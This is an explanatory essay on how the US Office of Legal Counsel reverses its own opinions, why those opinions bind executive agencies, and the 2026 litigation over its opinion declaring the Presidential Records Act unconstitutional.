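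The Office explained both reversals as corrections of poor legal reasoning. The 2022 opinions may well contain errors, since the Office wrote them within months of the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. But the timing of the reversals fits a change of leadership much better than a discovery of errors, since the two administrations sharply disagreed about abortion.

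### The 2026 opinion on state reporting

The most recent reversal shows how OLC now justifies a departure. Under section 404 of the 1996 welfare law, a "State" that accepts certain federal grants must regularly give the immigration authorities the names and addresses of people it "knows" are in the country unlawfully. In its 1998 opinion *Construction of State Reporting Requirements in Section 404*, OLC decided that the "better" reading covered only the agencies that run the programs funded by those grants, so a state's motor vehicle department, for instance, would not have to report anyone.

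The Department of Health and Human Services asked OLC in June 2026 to reconsider. The Justice Department (2026) announced on September 2 that, as a result, every agency in a participating state must report. Joshua Craddock, the deputy who signed the opinion, acknowledged a "long tradition of general adherence" to executive branch precedent. He then wrote that OLC may withdraw an opinion when it finds significant "errors in the supporting legal reasoning", a phrase he took from the July 2025 abortion opinion.

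That is a lower standard than the Supreme Court applies to itself, since the Court normally requires a reason beyond the belief that a decision was wrong. Craddock did add that the old reading had reduced the information available to immigration authorities. But if significant error is enough, the rule on precedent protects only opinions with small or doubtful errors, and OLC has come close to Dehn's position.

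Craddock's argument has all the features that make these cases hard to sort. The 1998 lawyers did not address his two best points, though by their own standards they should have. In a neighboring subsection, Congress imposed a duty on each federal "agency that administers a program", so it knew how to write the narrower rule. Elsewhere in the same law, it distinguished a "State" from a "State agency".

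Other criticisms are weaker. The 1998 lawyers had argued that the broad reading would make some of the law's other reporting duties redundant, because they expected all states to accept the main welfare grant. Craddock called that prediction inaccurate, citing American Samoa. But American Samoa is a territory, and all fifty states take part, according to the Justice Department's own press release. His better answer was that separate duties let the government cut off each program's funding separately.

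Craddock also accused the 1998 lawyers of "disregarding" the law's definition of "State", which lists the fifty states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Yet he later described their view that the definition settled which places count as states, but not which parts of a state government must report. He may be right that this was unpersuasive, but they did not disregard the definition. His opinion corrects some real omissions, but it also reflects a different way of reading statutes. The 1998 lawyers found "State" ambiguous and consulted congressional reports, while Craddock found it clear and gave those reports no weight.

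In a footnote, Craddock went beyond the question the department had asked, although under the 2010 memorandum OLC's lawyers should avoid issues that a request does not squarely present. Under a 2000 regulation, an agency "knows" that someone is in the country unlawfully only after a formal finding backed by a decision of the immigration authorities, such as a final deportation order. Craddock wrote that this threshold was too high. That view could matter as much as the main holding, because widening the group of agencies that must report has little effect if those agencies rarely "know" that anyone is in the country unlawfully.

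The states had relied on the old reading for 28 years. Craddock applied the new reading only to future conduct, so federal agencies cannot reclaim money from states that complied with the 1998 opinion. For the future, he gave the states' reliance little weight. He quoted a 2026 Supreme Court decision on "the reliance interests of the American people", which he used to mean the public's interest in having the law enforced as Congress wrote it. That interest would favor correcting every erroneous opinion, however long others had relied on it.

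### How unusual the pace is

In late November 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's index listed 41 opinions from 2025 and 2026. Two date from the final week of the Biden administration, and the other 39 were issued under Trump. At least 6 of those 39, or about 15 percent, abandoned an earlier position. Morrison called such departures rare among the 1,191 opinions he studied, but at this rate he would have found roughly 180.

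The comparison exaggerates the change in one respect. OLC published about 36 opinions a year in Morrison's period and has published about 21 a year since the start of 2025. The Office has a strong reason to publish any reversal of a published opinion, because agencies may still be following the old one, so reversals make up a larger share when it publishes less. Counting departures over time avoids this problem. At the recent rate of six in 22 months, there would still be more than 100 over Morrison's 33 years.

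Six is a small number, though, and new administrations probably make many of their reversals early. A fairer comparison would set Trump's first two years against those of earlier Presidents. Morrison may also have counted differently, for example by leaving out opinions of Attorneys General such as Cummings. But the true number since 2025 could be higher than six. Pettit disavowed other OLC writings on monuments in a footnote, and a similar footnote elsewhere would be easy to miss.

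All six reversals support the administration's policies on public land, abortion, immigration or capital punishment, though only the monuments opinion clearly expands the President's own power, and the death-penalty opinion narrows the Attorney General's. This is partly because officials choose what to ask the Office. The White House or an agency requested at least three of the six reconsiderations, and an official has little reason to request one that would hinder the administration's policies.

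Morrison's exceptions don't cover most of these cases either. He would let OLC accommodate a President's settled views about the Constitution, but all six opinions mainly interpret statutes. OLC did not give new leadership as its reason in any of them. If new leadership was the real cause of some of the changes, Roberts's complaint about "further reflection" applies to OLC as well.

The new opinions have quickly become precedents. In February 2026, two months after OLC broadened the meaning of "means-tested public benefit", it applied the term to federal housing assistance. In May it did the same for a program that subsidizes phone service. Craddock cited three of the 2025 reversals in his September opinion. A future head of the Office could also cite them as authority for correcting "errors in the supporting legal reasoning", and restore the 2022 opinions.

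## Why an opinion binds executive agencies

After OLC replaced its 1998 opinion on state reporting in September 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services had to apply the new reading, even if its own lawyers preferred the old one. Almost everyone in Washington accepts that OLC's opinions bind executive agencies. Clarke and Epps quote judges, senators, journalists and administrations of both parties who treat them as binding. But Congress has never enacted this rule, and Woodrow Wilson seems to have been the first President to order anything like it, in 1918.

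### What the legal texts provide

Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, the Attorney General must give "his advice and opinion upon questions of law" when the President or a department head asks for it. The Act does not expressly require the official who asked to follow the answer. Clarke and Epps checked dictionaries of the period, which mostly defined "opinion" as a belief or sentiment. The Constitution also lets the President require a written "Opinion" from the head of each department, and nobody has understood a Treasury Secretary's opinion to bind the rest of the government.

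The modern statutes are in the U.S. Code's *Title 28*. Two executive orders and a Justice Department regulation complete the list.

| Text | What it provides | Must agencies follow the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary Act of 1789 | The Attorney General answers legal questions from the President and department heads | Not stated |
| 28 U.S.C. 511 and 512 | The same duty in current law | Not stated |
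| 28 U.S.C. 513 | The Army, Navy and Air Force send some legal questions to the Attorney General "for disposition" | Arguably, for those three departments |
| 28 U.S.C. 510 | The Attorney General may delegate any function within the Justice Department | Not stated |
| 28 C.F.R. 0.25 (the regulation) | OLC drafts the Attorney General's formal opinions and advises agencies | Not stated |
| Executive Order 12146 (1979) | Some agencies must take their legal disputes to the Attorney General | Not stated |
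| Executive Order 14215 (2025) | The President and the Attorney General interpret the law for the executive branch | Yes |

Clarke and Epps regard "for disposition" in section 513 as the closest Congress came to making the Attorney General's views binding. An official note under the section casts doubt on even that. When Congress rewrote the provision in 1966, the phrase replaced longer wording under which the Attorney General could refer the question to "the proper officer in his department" or deal with it in some other way. The phrase therefore seems to concern who at the Justice Department handles the question, rather than whether the Army must follow the answer.

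Section 510 and the regulation can give an OLC opinion the same force as one from the Attorney General, but no more.

President Carter's *Executive Order 12146* (Office of the Federal Register, 1979) requires agencies in a legal dispute with each other to submit it to the Attorney General "prior to proceeding in any court" if the President can dismiss both agency heads at will, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. Carter only "encouraged" other agencies to do the same. He did not write that anyone had to accept the Attorney General's answer, but he presumably expected it, since he put these provisions under the heading "Resolution of Interagency Legal Disputes". The Department of Justice reads the order this way and calls OLC the "arbiter" of such disputes.

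But many OLC opinions don't resolve a dispute. Clarke and Epps give the example of a long 1996 opinion on the constitutional separation of powers between the President and Congress. Carter's order provides no basis for binding the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to that opinion, since the corporation is an independent agency that had no dispute about it.

### How the custom grew

The first Attorneys General wrote their opinions as letters to colleagues and usually "recommended" a course of action. In 1798 Charles Lee told the Secretary of War that he did "not think it reasonable" to withhold certain land certificates, and suggested issuing them. By 1849 the tone had changed, and Reverdy Johnson declared a question "not open to controversy" for his own office and the Treasury because an earlier Attorney General had "adjudicated" it.

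Some later Attorneys General did not share Johnson's view. In 1882 President Arthur asked Benjamin Brewster about Interior Department officials who seemed reluctant to follow an earlier opinion. Brewster replied that an Attorney General's duty ended when he gave his opinion, which was "advisory only", and that he had no control over what the department's head did next. In 1911 George Wickersham declined even to tell the Interior Department whether certain land counted as "Indian country", because he thought the question was for judges. OLC regularly answers such questions today.

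A 1918 order by President Wilson made the Attorney General's opinions "binding upon all departments, bureaus, agencies or offices therewith concerned". Scholars are unsure whether the order lapsed when the wartime statute it was based on expired. In the same year, in *Smith v. Jackson*, the Supreme Court criticized a government auditor for not deferring to a ruling by the Attorney General.

In *The Opinions by the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel*, Garrison (2013) argues that these opinions have been "quasi-judicial" and decisive within the executive branch since the first Attorney General. Clarke and Epps think the executive branch invented the binding opinion gradually and fairly recently. The 1882 exchange supports their view, since an Attorney General would hardly have called his opinions advisory if a settled rule had made them binding. But the exchange does not show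 how often officials ignored an opinion, and they may have followed most opinions simply because they had no better source of legal advice.

Even OLC's leaders have not claimed a statutory basis. Karl Thompson, a former acting head, described its opinions as "binding by custom and practice". Clarke and Epps suggest that the custom may have spread because centralizing legal advice is good policy or, less flatteringly, because the Justice Department, like other bureaucracies, wanted more power.

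The best legal foundation for the custom is the President's authority. Goldsmith sets out the reasoning in Executive Functions. A President has to interpret the law to execute it, and those interpretations bind the executive branch because the Constitution gives the executive power to the President. Presidents are busy, so they usually leave the task to the Attorney General, who leaves it to OLC. On this account, an agency follows OLC because the President wants it to. The account's weakness was that Presidents had seldom said in general terms that they wanted this. Carter's order covered only disputes, and Wilson's may no longer have been in force.

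On February 18, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties".

The order does not mention OLC. It plainly covers a formal opinion that the Attorney General signs. It probably also covers an opinion that OLC signs, because the Office is performing the Attorney General's function, and Clarke and Epps call the difference between the two "something of a formalism". An e-mail from an OLC deputy is hard to call the Attorney General's opinion. The Office claims that such advice is also binding, but an agency that obeys the e-mail is still mostly following custom.

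Section 8 of Trump's order creates another uncertainty, because it provides that nothing in the order should impair the authority that the law grants to a department or its head. A Cabinet secretary might argue that Congress gave her, not the Attorney General, the job of interpreting a particular statute. But presidents put this clause in most executive orders, and reading it so broadly would leave little of section 7, because nearly everything a department does rests on authority that Congress granted.

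### Three meanings of "binding"

For an official who receives an opinion, "binding" could mean any of these:

- She must act in line with it.
- She must not argue against it in public or in court on the government's behalf.
- She must believe that it is correct.

The government claims the duty to act and the duty not to contradict. It does not claim a duty to believe.

What the duty to act requires depends on OLC's answer. If OLC tells the two agencies in the earlier sanctions example that they must give the targets notice, they have to add a notice period or drop the plan. If OLC instead concludes that they *may* freeze the assets without notice, they can still give notice because they think it fairer or more sensible. An opinion that an action is lawful only permits it, and the agency or the President still decides whether to take it. Brewster's view of 1882 survives in this limited sense.

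Under section 7, an employee acting officially also may not "advance an interpretation of the law as the position of the United States" that conflicts with the President's or the Attorney General's opinion. This rule covers regulations, guidance and arguments in lawsuits, unless the President or the Attorney General permits an exception. Even before 2025, most agencies had little ability to argue a different position in court, because section 516 of Title 28 generally reserves the government's litigation to the Justice Department. The new rule matters more for agencies that can bring their own cases, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

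The restriction applies only to statements of the government's position. It does not stop an agency lawyer from sending OLC a memorandum asking it to reconsider, or an official from giving a colleague her personal view.

The text of section 7 deals only with official duties and official positions. Its heading, "Rules of Conduct Guiding Federal Employees' Interpretation of the Law", is the best evidence for a duty to believe, because it might suggest control over interpretation itself. The Office of Legal Counsel has used language similar to the section's text about independent agencies. In its 2005 memorandum it asked them to agree "to be bound by our opinion", and since 2010 it has asked each to agree that it "will conform its conduct to our conclusion".

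A duty to believe OLC's opinions would also make mistakes hard to correct. The Department of Health and Human Services had to follow the 1998 opinion on state reporting until OLC withdrew it, yet in June 2026 the department could ask the Office to reconsider. If officials had to think every opinion correct, they could not honestly make such a request. An agency lawyer can therefore write, "OLC's opinion controls here, although I think the other reading is better," and still comply fully.

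### Should there be one legal position?

The usual defense of the custom starts from the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one President. If the Treasury and the State Department apply the same clause in opposite ways, the President is in effect executing two different laws. Fairness also supports the custom, since people whose assets the government freezes should not get notice from one agency and none from another when the same constitutional rule protects them all. Daniel Meador, whom Garrison quotes, thought the Attorney General's office existed partly to give a "uniform, authoritative pronouncement of the law".

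The first of these points supports the President's authority more than OLC's, because a President could also get a single position from the White House Counsel or a committee of agency lawyers. Federal courts also manage without complete uniformity, since appeals courts can disagree about a statute for years before the Supreme Court settles the matter.

Binding every agency to OLC's answer reduces mistakes only if OLC reads the law more accurately than the agencies do. Suppose ten agencies must apply the same unclear statute, and each has a 60 percent chance of reading it correctly. On average, four will get it wrong. If OLC decides for all ten and is also right 60 percent of the time, the average is still four, but there is now a 40 percent chance that all ten are wrong at once. If the agencies judged independently, that chance would be about one in 10,000. In practice it would be higher,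 because agencies share many sources and habits, but their disagreements would at least show that the question was difficult. If OLC were right 75 percent of the time, the average number of wrong agencies would fall to 2.5. OLC may well be better on constitutional questions, which it handles constantly, and worse on an agency's own technical statute.

A single legal position can also strengthen the executive branch against outsiders. In *Weaponizing the Office of Legal Counsel*, Berman (2021) objects that OLC's binding opinions serve the executive in its conflicts with Congress. When every official has to take the same position, a congressional committee may never learn that the agency's own lawyers agreed with the committee.

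The need for an umpire is a stronger argument, at least where agencies disagree. Neither agency in the sanctions program can overrule the other, and it would be strange for the government to sue itself over every such dispute, so someone else has to decide. For many disputes, almost any final answer is better than none. If two agencies are arguing about which of them must pay a bill, for example, the public loses little when OLC picks the wrong one.

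People accept an umpire's bad calls because they believe the umpire would have made the same call against the other side. OLC tries to earn that kind of trust in disputes between agencies by letting each agency answer the other's argument. If an agency believes the White House chose the answer in advance, it learns from the opinion only what the President wants. It may still have to obey because of the President's power, but it has no reason to defer to OLC's judgment beyond the limits of that power. An agency that does not trust OLC therefore has little reason to follow an opinion the President never saw.

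This is why OLC's independence matters to its authority over agencies as well as to the quality of its advice. Goldsmith makes a similar point about the President's authority to interpret the law, which he compares to the power of the courts. The Constitution gives courts the judicial power, he observes, but nobody would think they used it properly if they ignored the law when deciding cases.

Defenders of the custom also worry that agencies would look for lawyers who tell them what they want to hear. An agency's general counsel works for a boss who wants the agency's programs to go ahead. If OLC's answers were only advice, an agency that was told "no" could seek a "yes" from its general counsel, or from a friendlier lawyer elsewhere, and proceed.

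Making OLC's answer binding prevents this only after an agency has asked. An agency that expects a refusal can rely on its own lawyers from the start, and unless another agency objects, the question may never reach OLC. Binding advice probably makes such avoidance more common because it makes asking riskier. An agency that could safely ignore the answer would risk less by asking and might hear a useful warning. The rule also doesn't stop the White House from choosing its lawyers, as Obama did over Libya. If Renan is right that informal groups of lawyers have taken over much of OLC's work, the custom does least to restrain the people with the most power to shop for a favorable opinion.

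### Independent agencies

Congress gave some agencies a degree of independence from the President. Typically, several commissioners run the agency, and a statute lets the President remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

OLC could not simply tell such an agency what to do, because the President had no easy way to enforce OLC's answer. Under the 2010 memorandum, OLC therefore issues an opinion to such an agency only after the agency has promised in writing to follow it. Clarke and Epps call the arrangement "quasi-contractual". The agency had a real choice, since it could keep its own reading of the law by not asking OLC for an opinion.

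Trump's 2025 order removed that choice on paper. The administration reasoned in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so every executive official is subject to his supervision. Section 7 of the order therefore applies to employees throughout the executive branch, including those at agencies that have made no promise to OLC. The one partial exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The order covers its supervision of banks but not its monetary policy, such as setting interest rates.

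When Trump signed the order, *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, and a commissioner who disregarded the Attorney General's opinion could argue that the President had no power to fire her for it. But Trump had already begun dismissing commissioners, arguing that the limits on removal were unconstitutional. One of the commissioners he dismissed, Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC, sued.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution puts the executive power in a single President, so officers who use that power must answer to him, and they answer to him only if he can remove them at will. The FTC issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues in federal court. These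 are all executive functions, and the agency "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

The decision also changes how the older rules on legal advice apply, although nobody has amended them. OLC asks for a written promise only from agencies whose heads do not serve at the President's pleasure. FTC commissioners now serve at his pleasure, so under its own memorandum OLC no longer needs their promise. Carter's 1979 order makes the same distinction, so the FTC has moved from the agencies he "encouraged" to submit their disputes to those that must. The same is probably true of most other commissions, since dozens have similar protections and powers. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered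 independent* (2026).

In ruling on whether the President could remove Slaughter, the Court did not decide whether a legal opinion from the Justice Department binds the FTC. If the commissioners adopted a rule that contradicted an OLC opinion, the President could replace them, but the rule would not necessarily be void. The majority's language about presidential control would help the administration argue that it was. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of that language was "exceptionally broad". In practice, the threat of dismissal will usually be enough to make commissioners follow OLC's opinions, because few will want to lose their jobs over a disputed reading of a statute.

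The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, and upheld the limits on removing its governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". The administration had dismissed Lisa Cook, one of the governors, without giving her a chance to argue her case, as Bomboy reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). OLC's practice of asking for a written promise therefore still applies to the Federal Reserve, but Trump's order makes the Attorney General's opinions on bank supervision controlling without one. If a governor refused to follow such an opinion, the President would have to show cause to remove her. He could cite the refusal as cause, but that assumes the opinion was binding on her.

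## Who can displace an opinion, and whom it does not bind

An agency that dislikes an OLC opinion can try to persuade someone above the Office. The Attorney General can take a question back and answer it differently, and the President can overrule both, as Obama did over Libya in 2011.

### Holder in 2009 and Yates in 2017

In early 2009 Congress considered a bill to give the District of Columbia a voting seat in the House of Representatives. Under the Constitution, the people of "the several States" choose the House, and the District is not a state. The bill's supporters relied on another clause, which gives Congress the power of "exclusive Legislation" over the District. OLC concluded in an unpublished opinion that the bill was unconstitutional. It had reached the same conclusion under George W. Bush.

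Attorney General Eric Holder and Obama both supported the bill. That April, The Washington Post reported that Holder had gone to the Solicitor General's office, which told him it could defend the bill in court if Congress passed it. Holder then rejected OLC's conclusion.

The Solicitor General needs only a respectable argument to defend a bill, which is a lower standard than the one OLC had applied. That office could therefore find the bill defensible even if OLC was right that it was unconstitutional. Holder's spokesman said that the Attorney General had weighed several people's advice and decided for himself that the bill was constitutional. If so, he applied the same standard as OLC and disagreed. But he did not publish his reasons at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether he had found a better reading or settled for a defensible one. The bill stalled in the House, and no court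 ruled on it.

Eight years later, an acting Attorney General opposed an order that OLC had approved for form and legality. Trump signed the order on January 27, 2017, barring most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. Sally Yates, an Obama appointee, led the Justice Department until the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee. On January 30 she told the department's lawyers not to defend the order. She wrote that OLC had asked only whether it was "lawful on its face and properly drafted", and had not considered what Trump and his allies had said about its purpose. She added that she was not convinced it was lawful.

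Yates overrode OLC only in part. She left its approval in place, and border officials could keep enforcing the order, but she refused to have the department defend it in court. Goldsmith objected at the time that the department normally defends a President's order if it has a reasonable argument, and that Yates had not said it lacked one. But she was right that OLC's review left out evidence a judge might consider. Several judges later relied on Trump's statements when they ruled against versions of the travel ban, although the Supreme Court upheld the third version 5–4 in 2018.

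Trump dismissed Yates the same evening, and her replacement told the lawyers to defend the order. Holder's decision lasted because it suited the President. An Attorney General can reject an OLC opinion, but a President who prefers that opinion can replace the Attorney General.

### How the Supreme Court has used OLC's opinions

OLC opinions do not bind courts or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. A judge may still find an opinion persuasive, or defer to it as judges have sometimes deferred to expert agencies.

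Sonia Mittal, a Justice Department trial attorney writing in her own name, collected every Supreme Court opinion, including concurrences and dissents, that cited a specific OLC opinion, memorandum or piece of testimony (*OLC's Day in Court*, 2015). She found none before 1980, three from the 1980s, five from the 1990s, five from the 2000s and seven from 2010 until she published. The 20 Supreme Court opinions come from 16 cases, and 12 are concurrences or dissents. OLC had published more than a thousand opinions by then.

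A Supreme Court majority explicitly deferred to OLC in only one case, *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998). A dentist had refused to treat a patient with HIV in his office, and the Court held that HIV infection counted as a disability even without symptoms. It quoted at length from a 1988 OLC opinion on an earlier disability law and gave that opinion *Skidmore* deference. Under this standard, named after a 1944 case, a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Every agency that had considered the question under the earlier law had reached the same answer, so the Court might well have ruled the same way without OLC.

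The Court was less receptive in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Attorney General John Ashcroft had relied on an OLC opinion when he ruled that doctors could not prescribe federally controlled drugs for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed. The Court refused to defer to his ruling and rejected it. Mittal found that when justices do use OLC's work, they mostly cite it as evidence of the executive branch's past practice.

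She acknowledges that citations are a rough measure of influence. A justice may read an opinion without citing it, and her figures leave out the lower courts. The numbers are also low partly because few of OLC's questions ever reach a judge. But she thinks the Court has good reasons to be cautious. Judges defer to agencies for their expertise, consistency, procedures and openness, while OLC is an office of generalists that keeps much of its work confidential, and its recent reversals weaken its claim to consistency.

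Mittal also pointed out that agency lawyers face a dilemma, because an OLC opinion strengthens their agency's position inside the government but can weaken it in court, where judges may have more respect for the agency's own expertise. This disadvantage has probably shrunk since 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and agencies lost their strongest claim to deference. Courts can still give weight to an agency's reasoning under *Skidmore*, so an agency may do better in court with its own well-reasoned analysis than with OLC's.

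### The opinion on presidential records

In 2026 a federal judge considered one of OLC's most ambitious opinions within weeks of its release. The opinion concerned the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Watergate. Under the Act, the official records of Presidents and their staffs belong to the United States. A President controls the records while in office but must preserve them. He may discard records that no longer have value, but only after getting the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress might be interested, the President must also wait 60 days. The public can usually request the records five years after he leaves office, though he can restrict some of them for up to twelve years.

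The White House Counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. T. Elliot Gaiser answered on April 1, in OLC's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), that the whole Act was invalid. He argued that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and that none of them covers a President's papers. Congress can demand information to help it legislate, but he thought the Act served no valid legislative purpose. He also argued that Congress can regulate agencies it created, but it did not create the presidency. And he suggested that if Congress could take the President's papers, it could take Supreme Court justices' papers too.

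Gaiser relied heavily on history. In 1792 George Washington's cabinet agreed that a President could refuse to give Congress papers if releasing them would harm the public. For most of the next two centuries, Presidents kept their papers when they left office, and Congress sometimes paid large sums for them.

Gaiser's main obstacle was *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld a 1974 law that put Richard Nixon's papers and tapes in government custody. He argued that the 1974 law was narrower and responded to an emergency. As a fallback, he argued that the Court had decided the case wrongly.

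The opinion surprised people who knew the field. Christopher Fonzone, who led OLC under President Biden, wrote in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* that essentially no commentary had questioned the Act. OLC itself had told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised "no substantial separation of powers problems".

The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026), which later sued, alleged that the President and his lawyers first decided that the Act was unconstitutional and then asked OLC for an opinion saying so. White House Counsel David Warrington's account gives the allegation some support. He wrote that his office consulted OLC "because Congress never had" the power to regulate the President's records in this way. But he wrote this after receiving the opinion, so he may have been describing a view that OLC had since confirmed.

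### The new records policy

Gaiser's opinion freed the White House to write its own rules but did not require anyone to destroy or keep anything. The White House wrote its rules the next day. In *Records Retention Policy After Office of Legal Counsel Finding*, Warrington (2026) told White House staff to preserve material related to their duties "even in the absence of" the Act. Staff could not permanently delete e-mails or take records with them when they left. White House offices could keep their old policies.

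The largest change was that staff had to preserve a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained information not available elsewhere. Warrington encouraged them to put anything important into an e-mail or memorandum so that the original text would be unnecessary. He argued that keeping every text would be a huge technical burden and would discourage candid advice. By contrast, a 2014 amendment to the Act requires staff who use a personal account for official business to copy or forward the message to an official account within 20 days.

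Warrington wrote only for staff. He did not mention records that the President or Vice President personally created, or the Act's procedure for discarding records.

### The injunction of May 20

The American Historical Association and American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued on April 6. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and CREW, which had earlier sued over OLC's unpublished opinions, followed on April 24. Both cases went to Judge John Bates, a George W. Bush appointee. His May 20 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), granted most of what the plaintiffs wanted.

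Lack of standing keeps many OLC opinions out of court, but the historians and watchdogs could point to a concrete injury. They regularly request presidential records under the Act, and they could never obtain a record once it was destroyed. The government replied that its new policy complied with the Act. The White House's head of information technology stated that texts from work phones were still archived, so the practical change was smaller than the legal one, but he did not address personal phones. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not promise that the President would notify the Archivist before discarding records.

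Gaiser's opinion also deprived the government of a strong defense. Courts generally cannot review how a President manages records under the Act, because Congress left those choices to him. Bates reasoned that this limit on review did not apply to a White House that considered the Act void. If the White House had quietly kept fewer texts while accepting that the Act was valid, the plaintiffs would have had a harder case.

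On the merits, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same history. The government argued that two centuries of private ownership showed that the papers were beyond Congress's reach. Bates thought this history showed only that Congress had not yet used its power. He found that power in two places:

- **The Property Clause.** Congress may make rules for "other Property belonging to the United States". The government argued that this meant land and similar property. Bates replied that the Supreme Court had applied the clause to electricity and wild animals. Government employees' work already belongs to the government, and Congress could apply the same rule to future Presidents before they acquired any rights in their papers.
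- **The Necessary and Proper Clause.** Congress may pass laws that help the other branches do their work. Preserved records let a new President see what earlier ones decided and why, and they discourage misconduct.

The government also argued that the Act interfered with the presidency because advisers would be less frank if they expected the public to read their words, and because keeping records took time from other duties. Bates pointed to the waiting periods of five and twelve years and to the President's right to claim executive privilege in court. The government had given no evidence of what compliance cost. Every President had complied for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term, and the new policy imposed many of the same burdens.

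Bates relied on the Property Clause and the Necessary and Proper Clause, and he criticized OLC for mentioning neither. He was too harsh about the second, since Gaiser used the phrase "necessary and proper" on his first page and rejected the idea that the Act helped the other branches use their powers. But if Bates was right about the Property Clause, OLC left out one of the main arguments for the Act, which its own rules required it to address. The government's lawyers had to answer that argument in court.

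Bates did not accept everything the plaintiffs argued either. The American Historical Association's *AHA v. Trump As Filed Complaint* (2026) accused OLC of making "no serious effort" to distinguish the 1977 case. Bates agreed with OLC that the two laws differed in important ways, and he treated the 1977 case as highly informative rather than controlling. He also ruled only that the Act was "likely" constitutional, because the lawsuit was at an early stage.

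He ordered White House officials to comply with the Act and to stop relying on both OLC's opinion and Warrington's policy. But several of the defendants fell outside the order:

| Defendant | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House offices and staff, including the chief of staff | Yes | They were probably failing to follow the Act fully |
| The Vice President's staff | Yes | Same reason |
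| The President | No | Courts generally may not order a President how to perform official duties |
| The Vice President | No | Bates did not need to decide whether he could |
| The National Archives and the Archivist | No | No sign that they had stopped following the Act |
| The Justice Department and the Attorney General | No | The Act gives them no duties, and they had not caused the harm |

The injunction requires an aide to preserve a note the President sends, but nobody violates it if the President writes a note and throws it away himself.

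The order also left Gaiser's opinion in place. Bates described OLC's opinions as authoritative within the executive branch, but he gave this one no deference on whether the Act was constitutional. He cited OLC's 1978 testimony as evidence of how the executive branch had long understood the Act, a use that fits Mittal's findings.

### The appeal

The White House filed a notice of compliance on May 28, and the government appealed on June 2. Bates paused the rest of the case on June 30 but kept the injunction in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. In August the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to uphold the injunction, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026).

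Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 16. In NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), published that day, the conservative lawyer Michael Edney described the government's position as one of many efforts over the years to cut back laws passed after Watergate. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a President's power over official papers. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over 'sad' push* (2026), summarizing a New York Times account, reports that one judge called the government's position "sad".

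Hostile questions often come before a loss, but not always, and the Supreme Court may make the final decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no decision on the appeal when it updated its docket on November 16.

Members of Congress could disagree with the opinion without waiting for the courts. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Letter to OLC* (2026), a May 4 letter to Gaiser, argued that only the courts have the power to "say what the law is". That goes too far, because an official has to interpret a statute to carry it out. The complaint is stronger against the White House's next step, replacing an act of Congress with its own policy before any judge had ruled.

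### When an opinion protects the people who follow it

Suppose a White House aide deleted a text from her personal phone in April because Warrington's policy allowed it. She could point to OLC's opinion if anyone later accused her of breaking the law. If she deleted a similar text after the injunction took effect, the opinion could not excuse her, and she might be in contempt of court.

The protection an OLC opinion gives is most valuable when the possible crime is serious. This protection is partly practical, because the Justice Department brings federal prosecutions and is reluctant to charge people for doing what its own lawyers approved. In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey refused to investigate CIA officers for waterboarding because OLC had found it lawful. His successor, Eric Holder, took a similar position in 2009, even as the department withdrew the interrogation opinions. He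 said it would be unfair to prosecute people for conduct that the department had "sanctioned in advance".

A less forgiving Attorney General could decide otherwise, so officials also need a defense that works in court. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions. Ohio then prosecuted them for refusing, because the commission had misstated the law. The Supreme Court reversed most of the convictions, since a government may not punish people for doing what its own representatives told them was legal. Courts have since applied the principle to federal officials' advice. Broadly, a defendant must show three things:

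1. An official with authority over the subject told the defendant that the conduct was lawful.
2. The defendant actually relied on that advice.
3. The reliance was reasonable.

An OLC opinion should usually satisfy the first requirement. The other two limit its protection. An officer who learned of the opinion only afterward did not rely on it. An agency that gave OLC false facts, or an interrogator who used a harsher method than OLC had approved, could not reasonably claim its protection. Holder ordered a review of interrogations that may have gone beyond the approved techniques, but it ended in 2012 without charges.

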